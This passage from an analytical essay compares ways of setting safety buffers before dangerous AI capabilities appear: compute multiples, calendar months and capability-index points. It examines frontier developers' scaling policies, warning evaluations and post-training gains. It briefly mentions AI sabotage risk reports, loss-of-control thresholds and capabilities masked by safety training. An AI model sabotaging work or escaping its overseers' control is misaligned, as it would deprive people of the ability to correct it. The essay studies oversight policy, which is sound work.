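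Toner suggests that one way to lengthen the adaptation buffer is to delay wide availability, for example by keeping the most advanced models private for some months. Publishing a model's weights does the opposite and, according to Pilz and colleagues, immediately ends the critical period for that model. They also warn that a joint pause by the leading companies is likely to work only while few others can reach the capability, because the access effect brings it within reach of more of them during a long pause.

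The other way is to predict dangerous capabilities earlier, using warning evaluations. If a developer with a six-month safety buffer tells public authorities as soon as a model triggers the warning, and open-weight models follow four to seven months after the first dangerous one, the authorities have 10 to 13 months to prepare. If the developer keeps the result to itself until it releases the model, the authorities have only the four to seven months. Toner thought in 2025 that the adaptation buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI's tests showed its models were close to having that ability.

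She doesn't claim the time will be long enough. If AI advances so quickly that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". She also limits the argument to misuse by people and is less hopeful that society could adapt to AI systems that escape control.

Legislatures may need more time than hospitals. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compares political institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In September 2026 he called for an extra year or two to prepare for more powerful AI. At growth of 35x a year, that margin would be 35x to 1,225x in effective compute. Stating it in years makes it much easier to see what a parliament could do with it.

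### When progress speeds up

A buffer in months depends on a forecast, because a test measures what a model can do now and can't detect that danger is six months away. To get six months' notice, the developer has to predict how fast its models will improve and then choose how hard to make the test. If the prediction is wrong, the buffer will be shorter or longer than six months.

The imaginary developer sets its alarm at about 4.1 units to get six months' notice at growth of 35x a year. If the pace doubles, that alarm gives three months' notice instead of six.

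| Pace of progress | Growth in a year | Six months is worth | Alarm should be at | Notice from an alarm at 4.1 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as fast | 5.9x | 2.4x | 9.9 units | 12 months |
| As predicted | 35x | 5.9x | 4.1 units | 6 months |
| 1.5 times as fast | 207x | 14x | 1.7 units | 4 months |
| Twice as fast | 1,225x | 35x | 0.7 units | 3 months |

A fixed 6x buffer loses time in the same way, but only a developer that promised six months has broken its promise, possibly without knowing it.

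Supporters of measuring the buffer in months can reply that developers can update the prediction. Anthropic's 2025 policy calls for a new forecast, at every full round of testing, of how much further training and better use of the model are likely to improve the results before the next round. If a model is only just below the threshold, the company may also allow less than the usual 4x of further training before the stronger safeguards are in place. OpenAI's 2023 framework included a monthly report. A developer that sees progress speeding up can replace its warning evaluation with an easier one or raise the alarm immediately.

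How well this works depends on how soon the developer notices a change in the rate of progress. At 1 unit, with growth of 35x a year, the imaginary developer expects to reach the hazard threshold in 10.7 months and plans to raise the alarm in 4.7. If progress then becomes one and a half times as fast, the threshold is only 7.2 months away, and the developer has a little over a month to notice and still keep its six-month buffer. A monthly review would probably be just in time. A developer that waits until effective compute has quadrupled won't look again for 3.1 months, and will then have four months left.

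If the pace doubles instead, the threshold is only 5.4 months away on the day of the change, so even a developer that notices immediately can't get six months. In this example, if the pace increases by more than about 1.8 times, the right moment for the alarm has already passed. A speed-up after the alarm also reduces the time left. If the pace doubles two months into the six, the remaining four months become two.

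Real developers would also have trouble recognising a speed-up from only one or two rounds of tests. Anthropic called its forecasts informal and hoped to improve them enough to rely on them when judging risk, which implies that it couldn't yet do so in 2025.

A cautious developer can plan from the start for progress to double in speed. To be sure of six months at that faster pace, it needs an alarm twelve months ahead at the current pace, or 35x below the hazard threshold. If the pace doesn't change, the alarm will come six months earlier than needed. The imaginary developer can no longer do this, because 35x below the threshold is 0.7 units and its current model is already at 1. It can make its next test easier, but it can't move the alarm back to that point. If it still needs six months, it has to slow its training or finish the safeguards sooner.

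## The case for using both units, or neither

A developer can use both compute and months to decide when to test its model. Under a *double trigger*, it tests after a set increase in effective compute or a set number of months, whichever comes first. Anthropic used a double trigger from September 2023 until February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) uses both units to decide when a model needs full testing. The company first runs a quick check of whether the model is "notably more capable" than the last one that was fully tested. A model qualifies if its effective compute has risen by 4x, as judged by automated tests in subjects relevant to the dangers, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning, better prompting and better agent software have accumulated. If a model meets neither condition, the company doesn't have to test it further unless the executive in charge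 of the policy orders a full round of tests.

### Why one of the clocks is a calendar

Anthropic used calendar time as a stand-in because it had no metric for post-training enhancements and was still looking for a way to include them in a single overall measure.

Anthropic estimates that effective compute grows 35x a year by multiplying three factors: 4.2x from more computation, 2.8x from better algorithms and 3x from post-training enhancements. The first two come from published research, while Anthropic calls the third an "informal estimate". At 3x a year, three months of post-training work is worth about 1.3x in effective compute, and six months about 1.7x.

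These averages would be good enough if improvements came at a steady pace. But a new way of training a model to use tools might be worth 3x in one month, and later improvements might add very little for the rest of the year. A calendar trigger can't detect such a jump, so a developer still needs someone with the authority to order an early test.

In 2024, Google's first framework paired its 6x interval with a three-month one. NAVER, a South Korean internet company, adopted a similar rule that year for the risk of losing control of an AI system. The company aimed to test every quarter, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold.

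### What the second clock adds

Let i be the evaluation interval in effective compute, c the calendar interval in months and g the growth rate. The most that effective compute can grow between two tests is the smaller of i and g^(c/12). With a safety buffer of b, the guaranteed remaining margin is therefore

b / min(i, g^(c/12)).

Anthropic's 2023 policy set a 6x buffer and called for testing after every 4x increase in effective compute or every three months, whichever came first. If effective compute grows 35x a year, it grows about 2.4x in three months, so the calendar trigger comes first and the guaranteed margin is 2.5x instead of 1.5x. At that rate, growth would use up the margin in about three months, compared with six weeks under the compute trigger alone. The calendar trigger comes first whenever growth is below 256x a year, so the policy probably worked in practice as a promise to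 test every quarter, although people remember it for its compute multiples.

The compute trigger matters if progress speeds up a lot. If effective compute grows 1,225x a year, it quadruples in 2.3 months, and the developer has to test before the quarter is over. If progress is very slow, the calendar trigger makes the developer test a model that has hardly changed, which wastes some effort but isn't dangerous.

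A double trigger determines only when to test. The buffer determines how early the alarm goes off, and a developer could state it in both units too, by requiring the warning evaluation to trigger at least 6x and at least six months before the hazard threshold. For the imaginary developer, whose hazard threshold is at 24 units, both conditions put the alarm at about 4 units if progress is 35x a year. If the developer expects progress to be half as fast, the six-month condition would allow the alarm to go off as late as 9.9 units, but the 6x condition still requires it by 4. If it expects progress to be twice as fast, the six-month condition requires the alarm by 0.7 units.

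Setting both alarms seems like the natural way to combine the units, because the compute multiple guards against overshoot and the months cover the lead time. None of the three companies' early policies required this. It would also have been burdensome, since the developer always has to act on the earlier alarm, and would still need a forecast to place the six-month alarm.

### What Anthropic changed in October 2024

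After a year of using its scheme, Anthropic lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six and dropped the 6x buffer.

Anthropic lengthened the interval because testing every three months had led its overworked teams to focus on running tests often instead of making them more thorough or improving their methods. In a review of its first year, the company admitted that the latest round had finished three days late because testers were using the time to get better performance out of the model. Some tests had also left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it was unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models.

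There is a good argument for testing less often but with better tests. In the theoretical model of testing described earlier, a more sensitive test mainly reduces the chance of missing the danger altogether, and missing it is worse than finding it late. A three-day delay also matters little compared with publishing results from a test that didn't let the model think.

The longer interval reduced the margin, however, and a change in the definition of effective compute reduced it further. The 2023 definition counted better fine-tuning as effective compute, but the later one covers only pretraining, which on Anthropic's figures grows about 11.8x a year (4.2 times 2.8). Quadrupling then takes nearly seven months, so the six-month limit would usually be reached first. In those six months, everything together, including post-training enhancements, grows by 5.9x. The table shows what would have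 been left of a 6x buffer in the worst case if Anthropic had kept it.

| Pace of progress | 2023 rule: next test after | Margin left | Later rule: next test after | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as fast | 3 months | 3.8x | 6 months | 2.5x |
| As estimated (35x a year) | 3 months | 2.5x | 6 months | 1.0x (none) |
| Twice as fast | 2.3 months | 1.5x | 3.4 months | 0.8x (past the threshold) |

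So Anthropic could hardly have kept the 6x buffer with the new interval, but it gave a different reason for dropping it. Anthropic wrote that it still aspired to a precise buffer, but that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently how large the buffer should be. It also disclosed that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the 6x buffer, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

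The company considered this a minimal risk as long as capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale. It added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. But they would be needed most when progress was least smooth, which is also when they would be hardest to make.

### The objections to the change

Some critics complained that the new schedule was loose. Under the 2023 rule, as Anthropic read it, each round had to finish within three months of the previous one. Under the new rule, a round starts after six months of improvements and should ideally finish within about a month, so completed rounds could be seven months apart. Anthropic also promised to do the preliminary checks only "routinely", without specifying how often. Defenders answered that Anthropic obviously intended to test at least every six months, which may well be true, but outsiders can't hold a company to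 an intention.

A more serious complaint was about who decides. In 2023, a model's score on a test was supposed to trigger the response. From October 2024, staff had to write a report arguing that the model was far enough from each threshold, and the chief executive and the executive in charge of the policy judged whether the argument was good enough. Critics pointed out that a chief executive has strong reasons to want a model released. The policy had also become less specific, though critics had expected it to become more specific as the company learned more.

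Defenders replied that the old policy was never as precise as it looked. It hadn't fully specified its tests, and the tasks it listed for judging whether a model could act autonomously were placeholders that Anthropic expected to replace. They added that the executives could only accept or reject a case for safety, and that a rejection meant stronger safeguards. This seems to be an accurate reading of the two documents, but it doesn't answer the point about incentives, since the critics worried that the executives would accept a weak case.

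Another defence was that the weak tests had done no harm, because the models of 2024 were so far from the thresholds that even much better testing would not have brought them close. This was probably true, but the defence gets weaker with every new model. It also depends on knowing that the distance was large, and Anthropic had just explained that it couldn't measure the distance with any confidence.

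### Doing without a measured buffer

Anthropic's replacement for the 6x buffer is the best case for using neither unit. If nobody can measure how far a model is from the hazard threshold, the developer can strengthen its safeguards as soon as it can no longer show that the model is safely below the threshold. Anthropic promised that it would then act as though the model had crossed the threshold. It expected that there might be a substantial period when it could neither show that a model was close to danger nor rule danger out.

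That period of doubt works as a buffer. Suppose the imaginary developer's testers can rule out serious help with a pathogen until the model reaches 10 units, but not after. The stronger safeguards are then due at 10 units, when the hazard threshold is still 2.4x away. This approach is attractive because the developer doesn't have to know where the threshold is.

The safeguards do have to be ready beforehand, though. A margin of 2.4x lasts about three months at 35x a year, and the safeguards take five months. The engineers wouldn't have known when to start, because nobody could have predicted that the doubt would begin at 10 units. The buffer also shrinks as the tests improve. If better tests allow the developer to rule out danger up to 20 units, only 1.2x is left, which lasts less than three weeks. That is alarming unless the safeguards are already finished, in which case the smaller buffer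 is efficient.

The approach also relies on testers who are willing to admit doubt. When testers make little effort, a model's failure on a test looks much like evidence of safety, so the burden of proof gives no protection unless someone checks how hard they tried. Anthropic required testers to assume attackers with realistic resources and to test models without the safety training that might hide a dangerous ability.

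A real case has since arisen at Anthropic, where one threshold is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but reported that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. When it launched Opus 4.5 the previous November, it had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. Doubt therefore led to a precaution before the company thought the threshold had been crossed, though how far before is not known in either calendar time or effective training compute.

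OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly describes treating models as having crossed a capability threshold when the company couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI also treats the best performance its testers get from a model as a lower bound on what users may achieve, because prompting methods and agent software keep improving. This covers the same gap as Anthropic's calendar trigger, but doesn't require retesting by a set date.

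### Testing rules in 2026

By the middle of 2026, none of the three companies still used a compute multiple to trigger testing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, replaced the double trigger with a Risk Report published every three to six months. Each report covers what the company's models can do, what safeguards it has and whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

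Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps that schedule and has two provisions for models released or used between reports. If Anthropic publicly releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any covered by its published risk analyses, it must publish an analysis of the new model. If it is using a model internally that could pose significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Multiples of compute now appear only in a worked example and in the changelog.

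The only regular schedule left is therefore based on calendar time, and it applies more directly to reports than to tests. Each report has to include test results for the models it covers, but the policy sets no separate interval for running the tests. A report may also describe the situation up to 30 days before publication, a delay that Anthropic introduced in July so that it wouldn't have to add very recent developments at short notice. The 30-day period for an internal model starts when Anthropic determines that the model poses greater risks, and Anthropic has no deadline for making that determination. At 35x a year, effective compute grows by a third in 30 days and 5.9x in six months.

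Google has moved towards testing at release. In February 2025, Google DeepMind still intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any model that might be an exceptional improvement. Under *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), Google does a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. For later versions, it does a quicker check after each round of post-training, using measures such as model size and general benchmark scores. It repeats the full assessment if the new version is materially more capable in a way that could undermine the earlier case for safety.

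This handles post-training enhancements more directly than a calendar does, because the check follows the work itself. The buffer is harder to define. Google's "alert thresholds" are supposed to flag a model that may become dangerous before the next full assessment, so the buffer has to cover any progress between assessments, but the framework sets no fixed time between them. Google can move an alert threshold to adjust to faster progress, or after an alarm if it concludes that the model is still far from danger. Moving it after an alarm is sensible if the threshold was badly placed, but outsiders have no number they can use to check whether it was.

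The same version introduces "Tracked Capability Levels", which mark abilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. For biological and similar weapons, the tracked and critical levels both concern attackers with low to medium resources, but differ in how much damage those attackers could do. Google wants proportionate safeguards at the tracked level. That level may also give some warning of the critical one, although Google doesn't estimate the distance between them.

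OpenAI tests models before deployment and compares the results with qualitative risk tiers. For biological and chemical weapons, tier 2 means giving a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, and tier 3 includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. The company allows for "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, but it does not specify their size in compute or months in its account of risk assessment.

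| Company | Main occasion for a new assessment | Size of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Every 3 to 6 months, or a significantly more capable or riskier model | Not stated |
| Google, April 2026 | First external release, or a materially more capable version | "Safety buffer", not stated |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Before deployment | "Appropriate safety margins", not stated |

Testing at release makes sense for guarding against misuse by customers, but less sense for guarding against theft. If the imaginary developer trains a model to 30 units and tests it properly only when it prepares the release two months later, the weights will have spent those two months on its servers under security meant for models below 24 units. All three companies allow for earlier testing, but the old triggers required it.

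The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI keeps the idea of regular triggers but lets companies set the numbers. Its safety and security chapter requires companies that sign to define "trigger points" for lighter tests throughout a model's life. They can base these on time, training compute, stages of development or other factors, but must justify their choice. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and can give this estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution.

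This amounts to using both units for different jobs. A company can measure progress in compute to decide when to test its model, and state in calendar time when it expects trouble so that it can plan safeguards around a date. But the code doesn't require the trigger points to be close together or the forecast to be right. A company could sign it and test after every 2x or every 20x increase in compute, as long as it could defend the choice to the regulator.

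### Distance on a capability scale

A third option is to measure the buffer by what the model can do, most obviously with Epoch AI's capabilities index. The best score on the index has risen by 14 to 15 points a year, so a six-month buffer would be about 7 points.

Suppose the imaginary developer sets its hazard threshold at 170 points, and its current model scores 155. The developer needs six months for testing and building, which equals 7.25 points at a rate of 14.5 a year. If it tests every 3 points, it has to add another 3, for a buffer of about 10 points and an alarm at 160. The arithmetic is easier than with multiples because points can be added.

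A better reason to like the idea is that the score reflects everything that makes the model more capable, whether a bigger training run, a cleverer algorithm or better agent software, provided the testers use the improvements. The developer then doesn't need a separate clock for post-training enhancements. Another reason is that outsiders can score a rival's model without knowing how much compute went into it.

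Anthropic has moved one of its thresholds in this direction. The threshold is meant to identify when AI systems doing AI research have started to accelerate it dramatically. In 2025, Anthropic defined this as two years' worth of growth in effective compute, roughly 1,000x, within one year. The 2026 definition is a doubling in the rate of progress of "aggregate capabilities", if automated research plausibly accounts for much of the change. On Epoch's index, that would mean a gain of about 29 points in a year. Anthropic hasn't committed to that index, and it admits the threshold has been difficult to define.

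A general index's main weakness is that it may miss the specific dangerous skill. A developer that trained its model heavily on laboratory protocols might make it far more useful to a bioterrorist without raising its index score. Even within one domain, the measured lag depends on the task. In AISI's comparison, GLM-5.2 was about three months further behind on longer simulated attacks than on narrow cyber tasks, a difference equal to half of a six-month buffer.

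Scores are also uncertain, as the 2-point gap between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 showed. If the imaginary developer's model is 2 points better than its measured score, a buffer meant to last six months lasts a little over four. Progress also comes in jumps. GPT-5.5 scores about 8 points higher than GPT-5, so a developer that tested only those two models could have missed a 7-point buffer entirely.

A developer could deal with the missing skill by building a separate scale for each danger, with tasks that range from easy to dangerous. Anthropic's 2025 definition of effective compute was already close to this because it started from performance on relevant tasks. A "4x" increase was in effect a distance on a capability scale, expressed in units of compute. Using the raw scores would remove one uncertain conversion, but the developer would still have to find out which score indicates danger.

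A developer using points would also still have to convert them into months, because its engineers need to know how much time they have. The result depends on the method. Epoch's two standards put its 8-point gap between open-weight and closed models at four and six months, while dividing 8 points by the average rate of 14.5 a year gives 6.6 months. A developer that needs a month for testing and five months to build safeguards would finish two months late if the gap were four months, and just in time if it were 6.6.

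## Whether effective compute measures the approach of danger

A 6x buffer is useful only if the hazard threshold stays where the developer thinks it is (24 units in the running example), no matter how a model reaches it.

Anthropic relied on the same assumption in 2025. If one model needed stronger security than the company had in place, Anthropic would pause training any other model with at least as much effective compute, because it considered the two comparably capable.

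The buffer can work even if ability doesn't rise smoothly, as long as the threshold stays fixed. For example, it would still work if a model were hopeless at laboratory work at 20 units of effective compute and excellent at 24.

### Gains after the training run

Researchers often measure post-training enhancements by their *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to give the same improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate it in four steps:

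1. Train a model with compute C and record its score.
2. Add the enhancement to a model trained with the same compute and record the new, higher score.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model would need to reach the higher score without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Davidson and colleagues relied entirely on other researchers' results for their fourteen examples of enhancements, which covered tools, prompting, agent software, ways of choosing between several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Usually they could find only a lower bound on how much training compute an enhancement was worth, by looking for a small model that, with the enhancement, beat a large one. In one maths experiment, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a fine-tuned copy of it picked the most promising. Together they beat a model with 175 billion parameters that had taken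 about 26 times as much compute to train, so the enhancement was worth more than a 26-fold increase in training compute.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20x on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking it to reason step by step | More than 9x on many benchmarks | None | 10x |
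| Picking the best of 100 solutions | More than 26x on maths | 0.05% | 200x |
| Agent software that searches over possible actions | More than 10x on coding | None | About 80x |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5x on science, more than 67x on maths | 10% | Unchanged |
| Training on human instructions and feedback | More than 3,900x at following instructions, none on many other tasks | 0.31% | Unchanged |

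Most of the enhancements were worth more than a 5x increase in training compute, and many were worth more than 20x. The largest numbers are the least trustworthy. The 3,900x figure comes from human ratings of how well a model follows instructions, which is what the training optimised. A gain can also look huge because extra training compute hardly helps with the task, so even a small improvement seems to match a much larger training run. When Davidson and colleagues estimated exact values instead of lower bounds, cleaned data combined with majority voting came out at 1,200,000x on one maths benchmark. They thought some of these estimates were implausible and trusted the overall pattern more than any single figure.

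So 5x is a fairly modest assumption. Suppose the imaginary developer's model passes the warning evaluation at 4 units, and the developer keeps its promise to stop training. A month later, an outside group publishes agent software that helps models plan laboratory work, and it improves performance on the pathogen task as much as 5x more effective compute would. The developer's model can now do what a 20-unit model could have done before. Its margin below the 24-unit hazard threshold has fallen from 6x to 1.2x without any new training. In the unlucky case, where the model passes at 15.6 units, the same software takes it to the equivalent of 78, more than three times the hazard threshold.

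The pause doesn't help here, because other people can go on writing software for a model they can already use. The developer could withdraw the model, unless someone has stolen it. It could also plan a larger buffer, but to absorb one later 5x enhancement and still have the original 6x, it would need 30x. That would put the alarm at 0.8 units, below the level of the model it already has.

This may be too pessimistic. Davidson and colleagues recommend that testers use the best enhancements available, and if they do, only enhancements invented later reduce the margin. They also suspect that combining several enhancements for the same task yields less than the product of their separate gains. Some, such as taking a majority vote, are probably one-time improvements. Anthropic's growth estimate already allowed 3x a year for this kind of progress, although a single 5x enhancement would bring about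 a year and a half of that progress at once.

A harder problem is that the same enhancement can produce very different gains on different tasks. Fine-tuning on cleaned papers raised effective compute by about 5x on science questions and more than 67x on the harder maths. If the imaginary developer judged by science questions, it would believe it had 1.2x left, but the model would be at least eleven times past the threshold if the dangerous task behaved more like the maths.

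Software written around a model still makes a large difference to its scores. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple set of tools and asked it to fix real software bugs from a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. It fixed about 33%, while the best public agent built on the same model fixed 62%. They projected that models with the best agent software would reach 90% in March 2026, nearly two years before models with the simple tools, which would reach it in January 2028.

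Nobody seems able to forecast these gains well. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a preliminary attempt connected with the non-profit SaferAI, admits to "a lot of" guesswork.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Developers have since found a way to spend much more compute after pretraining. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and the training reinforces whatever led to good answers. Companies train reasoning models this way, and these models also work through a problem at length before they reply.

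In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, an early reasoning model from the same company. On three sets of maths and science questions, the gain was on the order of 10x, which is more than a 6x buffer.

Raw training compute can miss such a gain almost entirely. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than its predecessor, although it was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. The figures are uncertain, and Epoch counted only the final training run. OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included.

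According to Epoch, until about September 2024 most developers used roughly 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. With the new methods, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute.

Suppose the imaginary developer's last model used 100 units of raw compute for pretraining and 1 for post-training, and the developer then triples the post-training compute twice. Total raw compute rises from 101 to 109 units, an increase of 8%. If each tripling improves the model as much as tripling the pretraining compute would, effective compute has grown 9x. A rule requiring a test at every 4x increase in raw compute would be far from triggering.

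In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI. The largest training runs grew about 5x a year over the same period, but they did not always produce the best models. Josh You, an Epoch analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

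Supporters of effective compute can fairly object that these points count against raw compute, which they never proposed to use alone. If effective compute means performance, as in Anthropic's 2025 definition, GPT-5 has more of it than GPT-4.5. But this definition makes planning harder, because a developer learns how much reinforcement learning has helped only by testing the resulting model. Anthropic also planned to track effective compute during pretraining, before most of the gains from reinforcement learning exist.

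The problem with raw compute may be partly temporary. Epoch AI noted an estimate that developers could scale this kind of post-training by 10x every four months. At that rate, it would soon make up a large share of total training compute, so further increases would show up in the raw count. Epoch did not expect such rapid growth to last much more than a year from September 2025. Other problems would remain, such as how to count the compute of a large model that writes training data for a smaller one.

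Longer reasoning adds another complication, because the gain depends on how much compute the user is willing to use. An early example is AlphaCode, a system that writes many candidate programs and picks a few to submit. Davidson and colleagues report that a version with 300 million parameters and a million attempts at each problem beat a version with 9 billion parameters and a thousand attempts. The larger model had taken about 100 times as much compute to train, so the thousandfold increase in attempts was worth more than a 100-fold increase in training compute.

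A model used like this has no single position on the effective-compute scale. The imaginary developer's model might be at 4 units for a hobbyist and past 24 for a criminal group with a large budget. Testers have to decide how large a budget to assume an attacker has, then spend accordingly. Generating many answers probably helps less with pathogens than with programs, because AlphaCode could discard many bad answers by running them, while a would-be bioterrorist can't check a protocol in a fraction of a second.

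### Whether one multiplier fits every scale

Even without post-training enhancements, effective compute simplifies by treating better software as a single multiplier on training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes this usual picture, in which the multiplier is the same for any amount of training compute.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether the factor is constant. They started from Ho and colleagues' estimate that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find where the improvement came from. They removed well-known innovations from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

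They also compared the LSTM, the standard architecture before 2017, with the Transformer, which replaced it. At the smallest scale, a modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. (Multiplying the separate gains of its components would have given 21.7x, so even at one scale the gains don't simply multiply.) At a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach, the advantage was 29x, and at the compute levels of 2017 it was about 77x. Extrapolated to 2023, the gain from switching from LSTMs to an early kind of Transformer was 352x by itself.

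Gundlach and colleagues therefore use a function, f(C), instead of a single number. A model trained with the new method and compute C / f(C) matches a model trained with the old method and compute C. A constant multiplier is the special case in which f(C) is the same for every C.

If the imaginary developer discovers an architecture like this, it could badly misjudge its next step. Suppose it measures a gain of 7.9x in small experiments and wants to raise effective compute from 1 unit to 4, so it plans a run with about half as many operations as the last one. If the gain at full scale is 29x, the new model reaches nearly 15 units. If the gain is 77x, the model reaches 39, well past the hazard threshold. The developer would notice in time only if it measured performance during the run instead of relying on its calculation.

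Most innovations don't behave like this, which favors effective compute. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer with one that lacked the main improvements made after 2017, and the gap stayed about the same as the models grew. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* similarly classifies layer normalization, a technique that makes training more stable, as "compute-independent" because it helped consistently in small and large models. A single multiplier is probably adequate for ordinary refinements like these.

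But refinements were a small part of the total. Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed a gain of 3,360x between 2012 and 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that came from the switch to Transformers and a better way of dividing compute between model size and data, both of which help more as compute grows. For a model trained with 10¹⁶ operations, which is tiny by modern standards, the total gain might be only 20x.

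The growth of effective compute also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger Transformers that all use mixture of experts, an efficient design in which only part of the model works on each token. These models are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so algorithms contribute no growth against that baseline, but their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows 63% a year. If raw compute grows 4.1x a year, as it has for notable models, effective compute grows 4.1x against the first baseline and 6.7x against the second. After a year, a developer with a 6x buffer would have some of it left by the first measure and none by the second, even though the models are the same. A recent baseline, like the one in Anthropic's 2025 definition, reduces this problem.

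These results are all based on small experiments. The largest Transformer in the comparison had 29 million parameters, about 6,000 times fewer than GPT-3, and the 2023 figures are extrapolations. Few researchers have studied how best to scale LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. The study also includes no experiments on training data and covers no innovations after 2023.

Ho and colleagues had looked for the same effect in historical data and found almost none. One version of their statistical model let the benefit of scale improve over time, and the fitted rate of improvement was close to zero. When they allowed no other kind of algorithmic progress, the model predicted about as badly as one with no progress at all. But training budgets in their data grew over time, so it is hard to tell whether a model did better because its methods were newer or because newer methods work best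 in large models. The controlled comparison, though small, deserves more weight on this point.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding and uses an extreme version of it. In the usual equation, capability C equals algorithmic quality A times training compute T. The alternative is

C = min(A, T) × T.

Here better algorithms help only up to the point where the developer has enough compute to exploit them. Suppose A is 100 and T is 10, so that C is 100. If the developer quadruples its compute to 40, C rises 16x to 1,600, which would more than use up a 6x buffer. C grows by more than 4x because the larger run also lets the developer benefit, all at once, from better algorithms that researchers had already found.

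The same work offers another explanation for the historical pattern. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large models because they expected compute to keep growing. If budgets stopped growing, they might look harder for methods that help small models, and the multiplier would then vary differently with scale.

The developer's multiplier, measured on familiar tasks, could also be too low for a hazard threshold, which usually describes something that no model has done. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* argues that efficiency at a given capability may often improve faster before any model has shown that capability than afterwards. The argument is theoretical, since nobody can measure the efficiency of models that can't yet do the task.

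### Training compute or release date as a predictor

Another way to compare the units is to test which better predicts what a new model can do. Pimpale and colleagues did this with 38 language models and six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, maths and instruction-following. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each forecasting method to the earliest group, and checked its predictions against the next. Then they added that next group to the data used for fitting and repeated the process.

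They predicted benchmark scores from either training compute or release date, both directly and in two steps. In the two-step versions, compute or date predicts a model's general ability, which then predicts its score. They measured general ability either by people's votes on which of two answers they preferred or by a single number that summarises a model's scores on other benchmarks. The table shows the typical error for frontier models, in percentage points.

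| Method | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through people's votes | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the summary score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The date did modestly better than compute overall. It did better in both two-step versions, but compute did slightly better when used directly. The errors are noisy because each group had few frontier models and some test periods lasted only two months.

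The release date also had an advantage because it indirectly reflects better algorithms as well as larger training runs. Pimpale and colleagues counted only pretraining compute, with an adjustment for models trained on unusually large amounts of data. Their measure is closer to raw compute than to effective compute, so the comparison can't show that the calendar would beat a good measure of effective compute.

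When they included models behind the frontier and looked only at how well each measure tracked benchmark scores, the order changed. The summary score had an error of 6.8 points, people's votes 8.0, compute 10.2 and release date 14.6. Release date probably did worst because a small, cheap model can come out on the same day as a large one. The results suggest that a measure based on performance is better than compute or the date. But developers can't score a model until it exists, so they still need compute or the date to look ahead.

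For frontier models, general ability rose in a nearly straight line with both the logarithm of compute and the date, and each line explained more than 91% of the variation. Because compute had grown steadily over those years, the data contain little information about how ability changes when compute grows faster or slower than usual. A developer needs that information because the choice of unit affects decisions only when the pace of progress changes.

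Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates to forecast three harder benchmarks. They chose dates partly because companies no longer publish the training compute of most frontier models. The missing figures are a problem for a regulator or a rival, but not for a developer measuring its own buffer.

| Benchmark and target | Central forecast | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair), 90% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
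| Cybench (hacking), 90% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench (AI research), human expert level | Around December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

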